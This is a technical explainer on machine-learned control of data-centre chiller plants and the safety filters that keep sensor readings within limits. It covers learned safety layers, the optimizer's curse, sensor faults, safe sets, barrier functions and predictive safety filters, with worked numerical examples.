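Some newer multiplier methods instead apply the limit at every step. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires h(xₜ) ≤ 0 at every time t, where h could be the supply temperature minus 45. This requirement suits a chiller plant, but the controller still has to learn to meet it.

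### A learned safety layer

The idea of correcting commands with a learned model of sensor readings goes back several years. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, proposed it with data-centre cooling as one of their main examples, and one of them later worked on BCOOLER. Their safety layer sits between a policy network and the plant. It predicts each constrained reading one step ahead with a formula that is linear in the command:

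next reading ≈ present reading + g · a

Here a is the list of commands, and g is a list of numbers that gives each command's effect on the reading. A small neural network calculates g from the plant's present state. The layer then finds the command closest to the original one for which the predicted reading is within its limit, C. If only one limit is at issue, two short calculations give the answer:

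λ = max(0, (present reading + g · a − C) ÷ (g · g))

corrected command = a − λ × g

Suppose the supply water is at 44.6°F, the limit is 45°F, and the policy proposes raising the setpoints of two chillers by 1°F each. The larger chiller cools more of the water, so g is 0.6 for that chiller and 0.2 for the smaller one (invented figures). The predicted reading is 44.6 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 45.4°F, which is 0.4°F above the limit. Since g · g is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.4, λ is 1. The layer subtracts 0.6°F from the larger chiller's increase and 0.2°F from the smaller one's, leaving increases of 0.4°F and 0.8°F, which bring the predicted reading down to 45°F.

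This is the same projection that enforces limits on several commands, but the permitted set now comes from a learned model. It is faster than BCOOLER's search, and it changes the larger chiller's command more because that command has more effect. However, the two calculations are correct only if at most one limit requires a correction at a time. A chiller plant could be close to its maximum temperature and its minimum flow at the same time, and would then need a more general solver, which the paper also describes.

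Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay inside a bounded area. They trained the linear models on 1,000 episodes of random commands, then trained a policy with the layer in place, repeating each experiment ten times. The layer prevented every violation during and after training. They also tried penalties near the boundary, starting at six different distances from it, and every version produced many violations.

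The simulated objects moved predictably, with no equivalent of changing weather or a broken pump. The tests also had the layer act before an object reached the real boundary. In the spaceship tasks, it began correcting commands 0.05 units from a wall in a corridor 1 unit wide. This margin has the same purpose as BCOOLER's, but its size doesn't change with the model's uncertainty.

In one study, a model trained on episodes that each repeated a single random command predicted more accurately but made a worse safety layer than one trained on commands that changed at every step. A low average prediction error therefore doesn't show that a model can distinguish safe commands from unsafe ones.

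### Predictive control with a learned linear model

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) is another early study that used a learned model to plan several steps ahead on a real plant. The controller adjusted the fans and water valves of many dozens of air-handling units on the server floor of a large Google data centre to keep the air temperature and pressure near their targets without using too much power and water.

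The program started with almost no knowledge of the building. For three hours it changed the fans and valves at random, within a safe range and with a cap on the size of each change. It used the data to fit a linear model that predicts the next readings from the last five 30-second steps. It then planned a series of commands, sent only the first set, and planned again 30 seconds later with fresh readings. Planning this often let it correct some of the model's errors before they grew.

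Only the commands had hard limits. For temperature and pressure, the program minimised a penalty that grew with the square of the distance from the target, so a reading 0.2°C away had four times the penalty of one 0.1°C away. The program could therefore plan to exceed a temperature target if the alternative used enough extra power.

In a test of about a day, temperature and pressure were both within a narrow band around their targets (±0.25°C for temperature) in about 86% of the data. A reading outside the band was not necessarily dangerous, since the temperature could have been too low, but keeping readings near a target most of the time is different from guaranteeing that they stay within a limit.

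Lazic and colleagues compared the program with the building's existing local controllers. Its running cost was 94% of theirs with the same kind of temperature target, and 90.7% when it directly controlled the temperature of the air reaching the servers. These figures include only periods when readings were close to their targets, so they leave out times when either system was controlling the floor poorly. The comparison was also short, with about a day for each version of the program and a week for the existing controllers. The existing controllers kept the temperature closer to its target and were cheaper when the servers were less busy and the incoming water was cool.

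The experiment also showed the value of varied data. A model trained on a week of records from the old controllers had 56 times as much data as the model from the three-hour experiment, but it kept readings near their targets less often and cost about 7% more to run on the study's cost measure. The old controllers had varied their commands too little for the model to learn what other commands would do.

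### Choosing the horizon

The prediction horizon should extend at least until a later command can correct the effects of a bad one. BCOOLER can send a new command after five minutes. If the correction then takes eight minutes to change the sensor reading (a made-up figure for illustration), the bad command can affect that reading for 13 minutes. BCOOLER's 15-minute horizon would cover this period, but a five-minute horizon would miss most of it.

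A 15-minute prediction is too short for deciding whether to stop a chiller. Suppose the example plant has 50 cubic metres of well-mixed water at 43°F, and stopping a chiller leaves it 40 tons short of the load. After 15 minutes the water is at about 44.1°F, so with σ at 0.3°F the command passes the filter. The water reaches 45°F after about 28 minutes, but the program may be unable to restart the chiller for two hours. BCOOLER left this decision to its hand-written rule for that reason.

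If every prediction had a two-hour horizon, a network could learn to underestimate the effect of the present command, because the highest reading in two hours also depends on the next 23 commands, the weather and the load. For example, if the old controller always lowered the setpoint when the water approached 45°F, the two-hour maximum in its records might be about 44.8°F whether the first setpoint was 42 or 44°F. A network trained on those records could predict nearly the same maximum for both setpoints, even though the readings would clearly differ after 15 minutes.

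A longer horizon also leaves less independent data. A 30-day month contains 2,880 separate 15-minute periods but only 360 separate two-hour periods. Overlapping periods provide more training examples, but many of them cover the same event, such as one hot afternoon. Weather and load have more time to change over a longer horizon, so the engineer needs a larger margin to get the same protection.

The best horizon can differ from one limit to another. Flow responds quickly to a new setpoint, so its horizon can be short. Luo and colleagues add that different horizons may need different inputs. An outdoor temperature forecast would add little to a five-minute flow prediction but could matter a great deal for a prediction two hours ahead. Since each constraint has its own output and training target, an engineer could give each one its own horizon.

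Planning step by step, as Lazic and colleagues did, avoids some of the blurring because the model represents each later command separately. But an error in one predicted step carries over into the next. Lazic and colleagues also assumed that the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water would stay constant, which becomes less likely the further ahead a plan goes.

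## How the prediction goes wrong and how to detect it

BCOOLER's early models fitted the plant's records well, but their predictions often depended only on the sensor readings and not on the commands. Luo and colleagues discovered this when they changed a command in the model's input, kept everything else the same, and found that the prediction often did not change. A filter that uses such a model cannot distinguish safe commands from unsafe ones, because the model predicts the same temperature for every candidate.

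### Why low error did not reveal the fault

The team had less than a year of records from the rule-based controller, which had never changed many of its commands. In a hypothetical example, the supply water always settles at the chiller setpoint, and the old controller chose 44°F in 95% of its records and 46°F in the other 5%. A network that ignores the setpoint and minimises squared error will predict the average, 44.1°F. It is wrong by 0.1°F in most records and by 1.9°F in the rest, so its average error is only 0.19°F. But if the learned controller evaluates a setpoint of 50°F, the prediction is 5.9°F too low.

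Testing the model on records held back from training would not expose the problem, because the same controller produced those records. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes the same lack of varied records in data centres, where routine operation covers few of the possible commands.

More training data from the same conditions can make a model less accurate under other conditions. In *From Forecasting to Feedback*, Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026) used data from a physics simulator to train models of a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. For the model trained on the narrowest range of conditions, they increased the number of training runs from 500 to 5,000. Its error under those conditions fell from 0.345 to 0.135 on a normalised scale, but its average error under other conditions rose from 0.960 to 1.060.

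Another problem arises when the old controller does vary a command, but always for the same reason. Suppose it runs one condenser-water pump at a load of 400 tons, when the plant uses 250 kW, and two pumps at 800 tons, when the plant uses 520 kW (invented figures). One model could attribute the extra 270 kW to the load, and another could attribute it to the second pump. Both would fit the records, but for two pumps at 400 tons the first predicts 250 kW and the second predicts 520 kW, and the records contain no such case. Statisticians call this confounding, because the load affects both the command and the power use, so the two effects can't be separated from these records.

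Confounding can make a command appear to have the opposite of its real effect. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, built a simulator for hotel cooling that predicted the effect of a valve position from the seven most similar moments in the building's log. The hotel's existing controller opens a chilled-water valve when a room is hot, so the log associates open valves with hot rooms. For some units, the simulator reproduced that association instead of the valve's cooling effect. For most units, moving the valve in the simulator changed nothing, and the predicted energy use followed past patterns.

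Ali and colleagues first added physics-based corrections for each unit. They later abandoned the simulator and trained the controller directly on recorded commands and their results, with a penalty for commands far from those of the version already in use. The new controller has only made recommendations that nobody carried out, so the team has not yet shown that it controls a real building better.

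A model can also seem accurate until its recommendations are put into use. *AI Chiller* (2020) describes this problem at a plant with five chillers, where the recommendations made the model less accurate by creating patterns that the old records did not contain. The team had to retrain the model on the new data before its accuracy was acceptable again.

### Changing one command at a time

The BCOOLER team turned its discovery into a standard test. The program takes the data recorded at one moment, changes one command, and compares the change in the prediction with the change engineers expect. In one example, the test raised and lowered the chillers' 42°F setpoint by 0.5°F to measure the effect on predicted energy use.

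The team worked out a few dozen expected relationships from expert knowledge and the records. For instance, experts knew that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy, so the team compared records with similar loads to find out how much. If the loads differed, the expected values could contain the same confounding as the model.

They then combined the tests into one score:

score = average over all relationships of (average |predicted change − expected change| ÷ scale for that relationship)

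In an invented example, raising a setpoint should save 4 kW and the scale is 4 kW. A model that predicts no change contributes 1 to the average, and a model that predicts a saving of 3 kW contributes 0.25. A lower average is better, and this score became the main criterion for deciding whether to use a new model on the plant.

Engineers can test the direction of a predicted response even when nobody knows how large it should be. At each step, *Modularized Neural Network Incorporating Physical Priors for Smart Building Control* (2024) replaces the recorded cooling with full cooling or none, and adds up every predicted temperature change that goes the wrong way. *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022) found wrong-way predictions in two types of network, including one whose training used physical laws. In a chiller plant, an equivalent test would raise the setpoint of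 every running chiller by 1°F and check that the predicted supply temperature does not fall.

After finding the fault, the BCOOLER team reduced the model's inputs. For each prediction, they started with the few commands that directly affect it, then added sensor readings that were informative but unlikely to cause confounding. A flow prediction might need only the flow setpoint and some readings from near the pump, while the energy prediction needs almost every command. They kept 50 of the 176 available readings. This sometimes raised the average error, which they accepted because the model responded better to commands.

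Choosing inputs this way takes knowledge of the plant. If an engineer removes a reading that affects the result, such as the load, the network may attribute its effect to a command.

Even with fewer inputs, the model did not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use. The team suspected that the rule-based controller had tied the number of pumps too closely to other conditions. They therefore discarded that controller's records and trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although this was only about a tenth as much data. They could not test each remedy separately during the live experiments, so nobody knows how much each one contributed.

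*Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) gives some independent support for discarding old data. In a simulated building, eight versions of a learning controller started with data from an old schedule, which heated the supply water to 77°C, 40 degrees above the best setting. All eight ended with costs near $37.20. The minimum was about $35.51, and the old data accounted for $1.61 of the difference. The test covered mild summer weather. According to the paper, the effect should be smaller when the old commands are close to the best ones, as they may be in winter.

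### How a search selects errors

A model that responds correctly to commands will still make some errors, and a search through thousands of candidates tends to find the errors that make a command look better than it is. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search for better aircraft wings, writes the predicted score of candidate i as:

sᵢ = yᵢ + εᵢ

Here yᵢ is the true score and εᵢ is the error. The errors may average zero over all candidates, but the model probably overestimates the score of the candidate it ranks highest. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. It also applies to limits, because the search tends to select designs whose failures the model does not predict.

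In a constructed case, 10,000 candidate commands would each bring the supply water to 46°F, 1°F above the limit. The prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5°F. The filter requires a margin of one standard deviation, so it accepts only predictions of 44.5°F or less.

A candidate passes if its prediction is too low by at least 1.5°F, which is three standard deviations. The probability of this is only about 0.135%, but about 13 of 10,000 candidates will pass. The search will probably choose one of them over a colder command that actually meets the limit, because warmer water saves energy. At the rate of 3% per kelvin used earlier, 46°F water saves about 2.5% of the chillers' electricity compared with 44.5°F water.

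With 100 such candidates, the chance that at least one passes is about 13%. With 1,000 it is about 74%, and with 10,000 at least one is almost certain to pass. To reduce that chance to 5% for 10,000 candidates, the filter would have to reject every prediction above about 43.8°F, a margin of 1.2°F instead of 0.5°F.

Real errors are not independent, because a network usually makes similar errors for similar commands. If all 10,000 candidates had the same error, none would pass in 99.865% of searches, and all would pass in the rest. In a more realistic case, all the candidates share one error with a standard deviation of 0.4°F, and each also has a separate error with a standard deviation of 0.3°F. The standard deviation of the total error is still 0.5°F.

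| Shared error | Unsafe candidates expected to pass, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.003 |
| Predictions 0.4°F too low | 1.2 |
| Predictions 0.8°F too low | About 100 |

The long-run average is still about 13 per search, but most searches let none through and a few let through many. The bad searches may also come one after another, because the conditions that cause a shared error, such as a hot afternoon, can last for hours. If the ten networks in an ensemble share the error too, their disagreement won't reveal it.

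*Conservative Surrogate Models for Optimization with the Active Subspace Method* (2024) reports this kind of failure in an industrial design problem. The design that an approximate model rated best violated the true limit on thermal energy by more than 10%. Adding a margin reduced the violation to less than 5%, and one setting eliminated it, though the resulting design performed less well than the true optimum.

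In *Two-stage Residual Learning for Modelling Strength-Informed Optimisation of Thermal Systems*, Ansar, Ashraf and colleagues (2026) checked whether optimised settings for a simulated oil refinery fell where their neural network predicted poorly. They trained a second network to predict the first one's errors and set a threshold for flagging unreliable predictions. This method flagged 12 of 123 ordinary test cases, including 10 of the 11 with high errors. But when they searched for the best settings under various limits on carbon dioxide, it flagged all eight solutions. In another search, which varied the supply of one crude oil, it flagged three of nine.

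These flags are based on predicted errors, because Ansar and colleagues did not run the chosen settings through the full refinery simulation. The errors were also small in absolute terms, at most about 0.1 kilograms per second in a flow of 44.

Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026) report much larger losses in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*. They simulated a chemical plant, trained sets of 20 networks on its data, and used each network to choose the most profitable settings. The networks fitted the measurements well and agreed closely with one another, but the models had many false optima, while the plant had only one optimum. The chosen settings lost up to about 30% of the achievable profit when the networks were combined with known physical equations, and over 50% when the networks learned the whole reactor from data.

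The training data covered the full range of settings the search could use, so the networks were not extrapolating. The data were also informative enough, since a conventional model with the right form of reaction equations, fitted to about 0.25% of the data, lost no more than 1.3% of the profit. The experiment concerned profit rather than a safety limit, but it shows that a close fit and close agreement do not make an optimised choice reliable.

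Shi and colleagues found a similar mismatch between a model's accuracy and the performance of the controller trained in it. Controllers trained in three of their tokamak models each completed five of six tests in the physics simulator. In the test it did not complete, the controller from the most accurate of the three models ran for 43% of the planned time, the shortest of the three, while the controller from the least accurate ran for 94%. They trained only one controller of each kind, so the order could be due to chance, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a model with low prediction error can still rank controllers in the wrong order.

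An engineer can look for errors that the search selects by comparing predictions with readings only for the commands that the plant carried out. If the predictions have no average error on held-back records, but the water is usually 0.4°F warmer than predicted after chosen commands, the search is probably favouring commands whose predictions are too optimistic.

A second model can also check the winning command. In the constructed case with independent errors, a second model of equal accuracy would let any of the 13 bad candidates through only about 2% of the time. Two models trained on the same plant's records will share some errors, so the protection would be weaker in practice.

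### When the sensors are wrong

Sensor faults corrupt both the model's inputs and its training targets, because both come from the same readings. Besides the mismatched units mentioned earlier, Luo and colleagues found sensors that drifted, jumped, stuck at one value or gave physically impossible readings.

Sensor drift is detectable when only one chiller is running, because the sensor at that chiller's outlet and the one on the shared supply pipe then measure nearly the same water. A plot of one reading against the other should follow the line where they are equal. Small differences are normal, since the sensors are in different places. A larger offset shows that at least one sensor is wrong, but not which.

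This matters for the 47°F setpoint described earlier, where the chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the master sensor on the supply pipe. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to miscalibration and judge the limit by the master sensor. If the master sensor were the faulty one, every record available to BCOOLER would look the same. The master sensor would still read 45°F and the limit would appear to hold, but the water would be at 47°F.

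In that situation, learning makes the plant less safe. A rule-based controller with a fixed setpoint of 45°F would produce water at 45°F, and the master sensor would read 43°F. The learned controller would respond to that reading by raising the setpoint by 2°F to save energy.

Only a measurement that does not depend on the master sensor can show whether that sensor is accurate. A technician can put a calibrated thermometer in the pipe. An engineer can also check the heat balance, because the condenser has to reject the heat the chiller removes from the water plus the energy the compressor adds. Suppose 960 gallons per minute return at 55°F, and the master sensor reads 45°F. The formula used earlier gives a cooling load of 960 × 10 ÷ 24 = 400 tons. If the compressor adds the equivalent of 55 tons, the condenser should reject 455 tons. But if the supply water is really at 47°F, the chiller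 is removing only 320 tons, and the condenser rejects 375. The 80-ton discrepancy is large enough to investigate, although a faulty flow meter could also cause it.

Slow drift is hard to see in the prediction error, because BCOOLER retrains every day and can learn much of the changing relationship. If the master sensor drifts low by 0.1°F a week, it will read 2°F low after 20 weeks. The controller could keep the reading at 45°F while the water warms to 47°F.

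Recalibrating a sensor corrects its readings but leaves the model out of date. Suppose a technician fixes that 2°F error after 90 days of data collection. One day later, the training set contains 288 examples from the corrected sensor and 25,920 from the faulty one, so the model may still predict readings almost 2°F too low. If the maintenance log gives the offset, the engineer can add it to the old readings. If the offset grew over time, no single correction will fit them all, and it may be safer to discard the affected records.

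If the supply sensor is stuck at 44.2°F, the plant appears to meet its 45°F limit whatever the actual temperature is. If those readings enter the training data, the model also learns that no command affects the temperature. The obvious sign of a stuck sensor is a reading that stays exactly the same while the flow and load change.

The forecasting model in Ali and colleagues' hotel system learns from every five-minute reading, so a bad reading is also a bad training example. The software fills in missing values, removes values that are not valid numbers, and restricts readings to a plausible range. It also caps the size of each training step, so one corrupt reading that passes the range check can move each of the model's parameters only slightly. These checks catch crude faults, but they would miss a sensor that is 2°F wrong for months.

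Sensor errors sometimes do little harm. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated 20 building zones that received extra ventilation when carbon dioxide reached 1,000 parts per million. With eight times the normal sensor drift, in 7% of steps the controller's decision differed from that of a controller with perfect readings, but air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed. Under normal drift, smoothing the readings raised the share of differing decisions from 2.6% to 6.3%, with no meaningful benefit.

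That result is less reassuring for a plant that operates at a limit. In the simulation, carbon dioxide was above the threshold about 41% of the time even with perfect readings, so a few wrong decisions made little difference. A chiller plant should almost never exceed its temperature limit. If the limit is 45°F and BCOOLER keeps the reading there, but the sensor reads 2°F low, the water is actually at 47°F.

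### When the plant or the weather changes

A model can become wrong even if every sensor is accurate. Suppose dirt and scale have cut a 400-ton chiller's capacity by 10%, to 360 tons, and most of the training records date from when it was clean. The model may still predict that the chiller can carry a load of 380 tons.

The average error may barely change if the load is usually below 300 tons. The engineer should therefore group the errors by load and check their direction. Temperature readings that are consistently higher than predicted at high load suggest lost capacity. Errors that begin on the day of a software update suggest that the plant is carrying out commands differently.

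Retraining on recent data helps with gradual changes, but it can remove rare conditions from the training set. By the end of winter, a training set limited to the past three months will contain no hot days. Discarding the rule-based controller's data has the same drawback if it contains the only heatwave the plant has recorded. One compromise is to keep that data for testing and check that the new model can at least predict what happened during the heatwave.

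Prediction errors can be much larger in unfamiliar conditions. *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control* (2024) found that a building model's errors were more than ten times as large where training data were sparse as where they were plentiful. The large errors also clustered, which could impair a building's temperature control for a long period.

Checking each input against its past range can miss an unusual combination. For two correlated inputs, a better measure is the Mahalanobis distance, D:

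D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Each z is the number of standard deviations an input is from its average, and ρ is the correlation between the two inputs. Suppose outdoor temperature and cooling load have a correlation of 0.9. On a hot day with a high load, both might be 1.5 standard deviations above average, which gives a distance of about 1.5. On a cool day with an equally high load, the temperature is 1.5 standard deviations below average and the load 1.5 above. Each value is still ordinary, but the distance is about 6.7.

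A large distance is a good reason to widen the margin or return control to the rule-based controller, but the model can still be inaccurate when the distance is small. Ansar and colleagues used the same measure to restrict their refinery search, and the optimised settings still fell where the model was weak.

### Exploration near a limit

BCOOLER needs exploration because it produces the kind of varied data that corrected its early models, but exploration also leads it to try commands for which its models are least reliable. About 14 times a day, it favours commands whose energy use its networks predict differently. The networks probably disagree because the plant has seldom used such commands, in which case the temperature predictions also rest on little data.

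The filter detects when the networks' temperature predictions differ, but not when all the networks make the same error. For an unfamiliar command, they can all predict a safe temperature when the actual temperature would be unsafe.

Engineers can reduce this risk by exploring only when the supply water is well below its limit and a spare chiller is available. Changing one command by a small step also makes the result easier to interpret. They should count limit violations separately after exploratory and ordinary commands, because 14 exploratory steps a day will have little effect on an overall average.

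The simulated tokamak experiments give another reason for caution with random changes. Shi and colleagues trained some controllers with random noise added to their commands. Those controllers completed only 5 of 24 tests, compared with 19 of 24 for controllers trained without the noise. However, they tested only one noise setting, and they added the noise during training inside a learned model, not during exploration on a working plant.

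### Forcing the response in the right direction

A designer can build a model that cannot produce wrong-way responses, instead of testing for them afterwards. Jadhav and Liu did this for the Frontier supercomputer in *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (January 2026). Their model combines many small decision trees to predict the power used by cooling and other supporting equipment. They constrained it so that the predicted power cannot fall when computing power, coolant flow or total heat rises.

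Such a constraint fixes the direction of a response but not its size, so a model can satisfy it while predicting a tiny increase in power when the true increase is large. Jadhav and Liu list no relationships that include supply temperature, and the model predicts power, so the study does not show whether the method would improve predictions for a temperature limit.

They then replayed a year of records in ten-minute intervals. For each interval, they used the model to estimate how much power the plant would have saved with slightly warmer supply water or slightly less flow. The estimate depended heavily on how strictly they reviewed the changes.

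| Review applied | Estimated saving over the year |
|---|---|
| Physical and safety limits only | 126.8 MWh |
| Saving in each interval capped at the "excess" power the model had identified | 82.1 MWh |
| Full review: familiar conditions, savings large enough to stand out from model error, no rapid switching | 13.4 MWh |

After the full review, changes remained in only 1,791 of the 49,869 intervals. Jadhav and Liu treat 82.1 MWh as a practical upper bound and 13.4 MWh as a defensible lower bound.

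Both figures may be too high. The "excess" is the total amount by which measured power exceeded the model's prediction, without subtracting the amounts by which it fell below the prediction. Random prediction errors alone would produce such an excess. The model's average error was about 0.0206 MW across the training and test records. If the errors were symmetric, half of that average over 8,311 hours would give an excess of about 86 MWh, close to the reported 85.2 MWh. The whole excess could therefore be prediction error rather than wasted energy.

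The 13.4 MWh estimate also subtracts a prediction from a measurement and keeps the intervals where the difference is large, so it can select errors just as a search does. Jadhav and Liu put the uncertainty at about ±13 MWh if the model erred in the same direction all year. But the 0.026 MW error they use would add up to about 216 MWh over 8,311 hours.

The replay also kept the temperature of the returning water fixed when it changed the supply temperature or the flow, but if the computers produce the same heat, water that is supplied warmer or flows more slowly should return warmer. Only a trial on the plant could show how much energy the changes would save.

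Other physical rules may help a model learn from limited data. *Sample Efficient Offline RL via T-Symmetry Enforced Latent State-Stitching* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses time-reversal symmetry, a regularity in how physical systems behave when their equations are run backwards in time. The method outperformed existing ones on small data sets, including in a test environment for industrial control.

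### Faults, signs and responses

Several of these faults look alike on an operator's screen, so the engineer should run the test before choosing a response.

| Fault | Visible sign | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ignores a command | Predictions barely differ between candidates | Change one command and compare the response with the expected one | Choose the inputs again and train on more varied commands |
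| Confounded or wrong-way response | Predicted temperature rises with more cooling | Compare full cooling with none | Use data in which the command varied independently, or constrain the direction |
| Search selects errors | Water is usually warmer than predicted after chosen commands | Compare these errors with those on held-back records | Widen the margin and check the chosen command with a second model |
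| Sensor drift | Two nearby sensors slowly diverge | Compare them with one chiller running | Recalibrate, then correct or discard the affected records |
| Reference sensor reads low | None on the chart of the limited reading | Use a calibrated thermometer and check the heat balance | Lower the limit by the suspected error until someone fixes the sensor |
| Recalibration | Readings jump by a constant amount | Check the maintenance log | Adjust the old records and retrain before running close to the limit |
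| Stuck sensor | Exactly the same value while the load changes | Compare it with related sensors | Remove the readings from training and return control to the rule-based controller |
| Wrong units | A limit that never has any effect, or always fails | Compare the raw value with a labelled instrument | Correct the configuration and the stored data |
| Ageing equipment | Water is warmer than predicted at high load | Group recent errors by load | Service the equipment and retrain |
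| Unusual weather or load | A combination of readings absent from the records | Measure the distance from the training data | Widen the margin or return control to the rule-based controller |
| Unsafe exploration | Violations follow exploratory commands | Count them separately from ordinary ones | Take smaller steps and stop exploring near limits |

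## Guarantees for sensor readings and the assumptions they need

A margin protects the plant only while it is larger than the prediction error. To guarantee a limit on a sensor reading, an engineer must also state the largest disturbance and the largest model error that can occur. The program can then calculate which commands keep the reading within its limit in every case those bounds allow. The limit on the reading becomes a limit on the command, and this limit changes with the state of the plant.

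### Turning a temperature limit into permitted commands

Suppose the supply water follows this rule, with every quantity in °F (a constructed example):

next temperature = temperature + d − u

Here d is the heating during one step, and u is the cooling the program commands. The program does not receive the value of d in advance, but the engineer knows d never exceeds 1.0. The plant can deliver at most 1.2 of cooling, and the water must stay at or below 45°F.

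At 44.5°F, the warmest possible outcome is 44.5 + 1.0 − u. Keeping this at or below 45°F requires u to be at least 0.5, so the permitted commands run from 0.5 to 1.2. At 45°F they run from 1.0 to 1.2, and at 44°F or below the program may send any command. The program can enforce this range by projection or replacement, as it would a fixed range. The guarantee now covers the temperature as well as the command, provided that the rule is correct and d never exceeds 1.0.

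### Safe sets

Keeping the next reading within its limit is not always enough. A system can satisfy all its limits now and still be in a state where a later violation is unavoidable (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*).

In the example, this happens if the cooling can rise by only 0.2 per step. Suppose it is now at 0.4, so the program can command at most 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 over the next three steps. With heating at 1.0, the water warms by 0.4, then by 0.2, and then stops warming. The total rise is 0.6, so the temperature must now be at most 44.4°F. At 44.5°F, the water could reach 45.1°F two steps later, even if the program raises the cooling as fast as it can.

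| Cooling now | Warmest temperature from which the limit can still hold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43.0°F |
| 0.2 | 43.8°F |
| 0.4 | 44.4°F |
| 0.6 | 44.8°F |
| 0.8 or more | 45.0°F |

The states in this table, and all colder ones, form the safe set. From each of them, at least one permitted command keeps the next state in the set, however the heating varies within its bound. Control theorists call this property robust control invariance.

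A check that looks only one step ahead would miss the problem. At 44.0°F with the cooling at 0.4, the program could switch the cooling off, and the next temperature would be at most 45°F. But the program could then restore only 0.2 of cooling, and the water could reach 45.8°F. So a rate limit that protects a chiller from sudden changes makes the temperature limit harder to guarantee.

If d can reach 1.5, the safe set is empty. Even at full cooling, the water can warm by 0.3°F per step, so from 44.0°F it could pass 45°F on the fourth step. A colder start only delays the violation, so no controller can guarantee the limit. To get a guarantee, the engineer would need more cooling or more knowledge of the heating. For example, if heating of 1.5 never lasts more than six steps and the plant always has time to recover afterwards, a plant already at full cooling can start at 43.2°F and stay within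 the limit.

For a system with few state variables, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can compute the whole safe set. This method divides the possible states into a grid and works backwards from the states that break a limit. The number of grid points, and so the amount of computation, grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 20 values for each variable, two variables need 400 points, but BCOOLER's 50 readings would need about 10⁶⁵.

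### Barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids the grid by describing a safe set with a formula. The function b(x) is zero or positive when state x is in the set and negative when it is outside. The program accepts a command only if:

b(next state) − b(present state) ≥ −α(b(present state))

The function α sets how much of the remaining distance the program may use in one step, and its value must never exceed that distance. In the first version of the example, without the rate limit, b can be 45 minus the temperature. If α allows half the distance, water at 44.5°F may warm to at most 44.75°F. In the worst case, that requires cooling of 0.75, compared with 0.5 if α allows the whole distance. The smaller α makes the water approach its limit gradually.

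With the rate limit, 45 minus the temperature is no longer a valid barrier function. At 44.5°F with the cooling at 0.4, its value is positive even though the state is already outside the safe set. A valid function must include the current cooling level, as the table does. Schoellig and colleagues note that such functions are generally hard to construct for nonlinear systems, and that the ones engineers find usually cover only part of the largest safe set. But once a function is available, checking a command takes little computation.

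### One step of a predictive safety filter

A predictive safety filter needs only a small set of states in which the engineer already knows how to keep the plant safe, rather than a formula for the whole safe set. At each step, it plans a route to that small set. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) proposed the method in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* so that any learning program could control the plant while separate code kept it safe.

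In the example with the rate limit, the small set could contain every state with a temperature of at most 45°F and cooling of at least 0.8. From any of these states, the program can raise the cooling to 1.0, which matches the greatest possible heating, and hold it there.

Suppose the water is at 44.1°F, the cooling is at 0.4, and the learned program proposes keeping the cooling at 0.4. The filter assumes heating of 1.0, which gives 44.7°F after one step. The strongest backup would then raise the cooling to 0.6, and the water could reach 45.1°F. The filter therefore rejects the proposal and finds the nearest command with a safe backup, which is 0.5.

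| Command | Cooling | Temperature afterwards in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Sent now | 0.5 | 44.6°F |
| First backup command | 0.7 | 44.9°F |
| Second backup command | 0.9 | 45.0°F |

After the second backup command, the plant is in the small safe set. The filter sends only the cooling command of 0.5 and stores the other two commands.

If the actual heating is 0.6, the water reaches 44.2°F, and the filter checks the next proposal from that temperature. If it cannot find a new plan, perhaps because the planning software runs out of time, it sends the stored command of 0.7. That command is still safe because the old plan allowed for more heating than occurred. The filter can keep sending the stored commands until the plant reaches the small safe set, where a simple controller takes over.

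This guarantee also requires a safe plan at startup. If the filter first starts with the water at 44.8°F and the cooling at 0.4, it has no stored backup plan, and no safe plan exists.

A real plant's model has errors in every predicted step, so Wabersich and Zeilinger make the limits inside the plan stricter the further ahead it looks. With limits scaled to 1, the limit at planned step i is 1 − εᵢ, where:

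εᵢ = ε × (1 − √ρⁱ) ÷ (1 − √ρ)

The number ε sets the size of the first reduction, and ρ, which is below 1, describes how quickly feedback can correct a deviation. In the paper's test, ε was 0.02 and ρ was 0.99, so the limits shrank to about 62% of their original size by the 20th planned step. The filter provably enforces all limits at all times with a chosen probability, if the model error stays within a small enough bound with that same probability.

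In the test, a simulated pendulum had to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. The learning program began with a little data from near the bottom of the swing. After eight attempts, about 30 seconds in all, it brought the pendulum upright without breaking a limit, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same program broke the limits. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose how much to tighten the limits by simulating many random cases, so the demonstration relied on tuning as well as on the theorem.

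Small departures from the assumed model can leave the filter unable to find a plan. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second planning problem that always has a solution. It permits violations but penalises them, and it steers the system back to states where the original filter works. In the cooling example, if the water reached 45.3°F, the filter would increase cooling as fast as possible instead of producing an error message. This helps the system recover but does not restore the guarantee that the water would never exceed 45°F.

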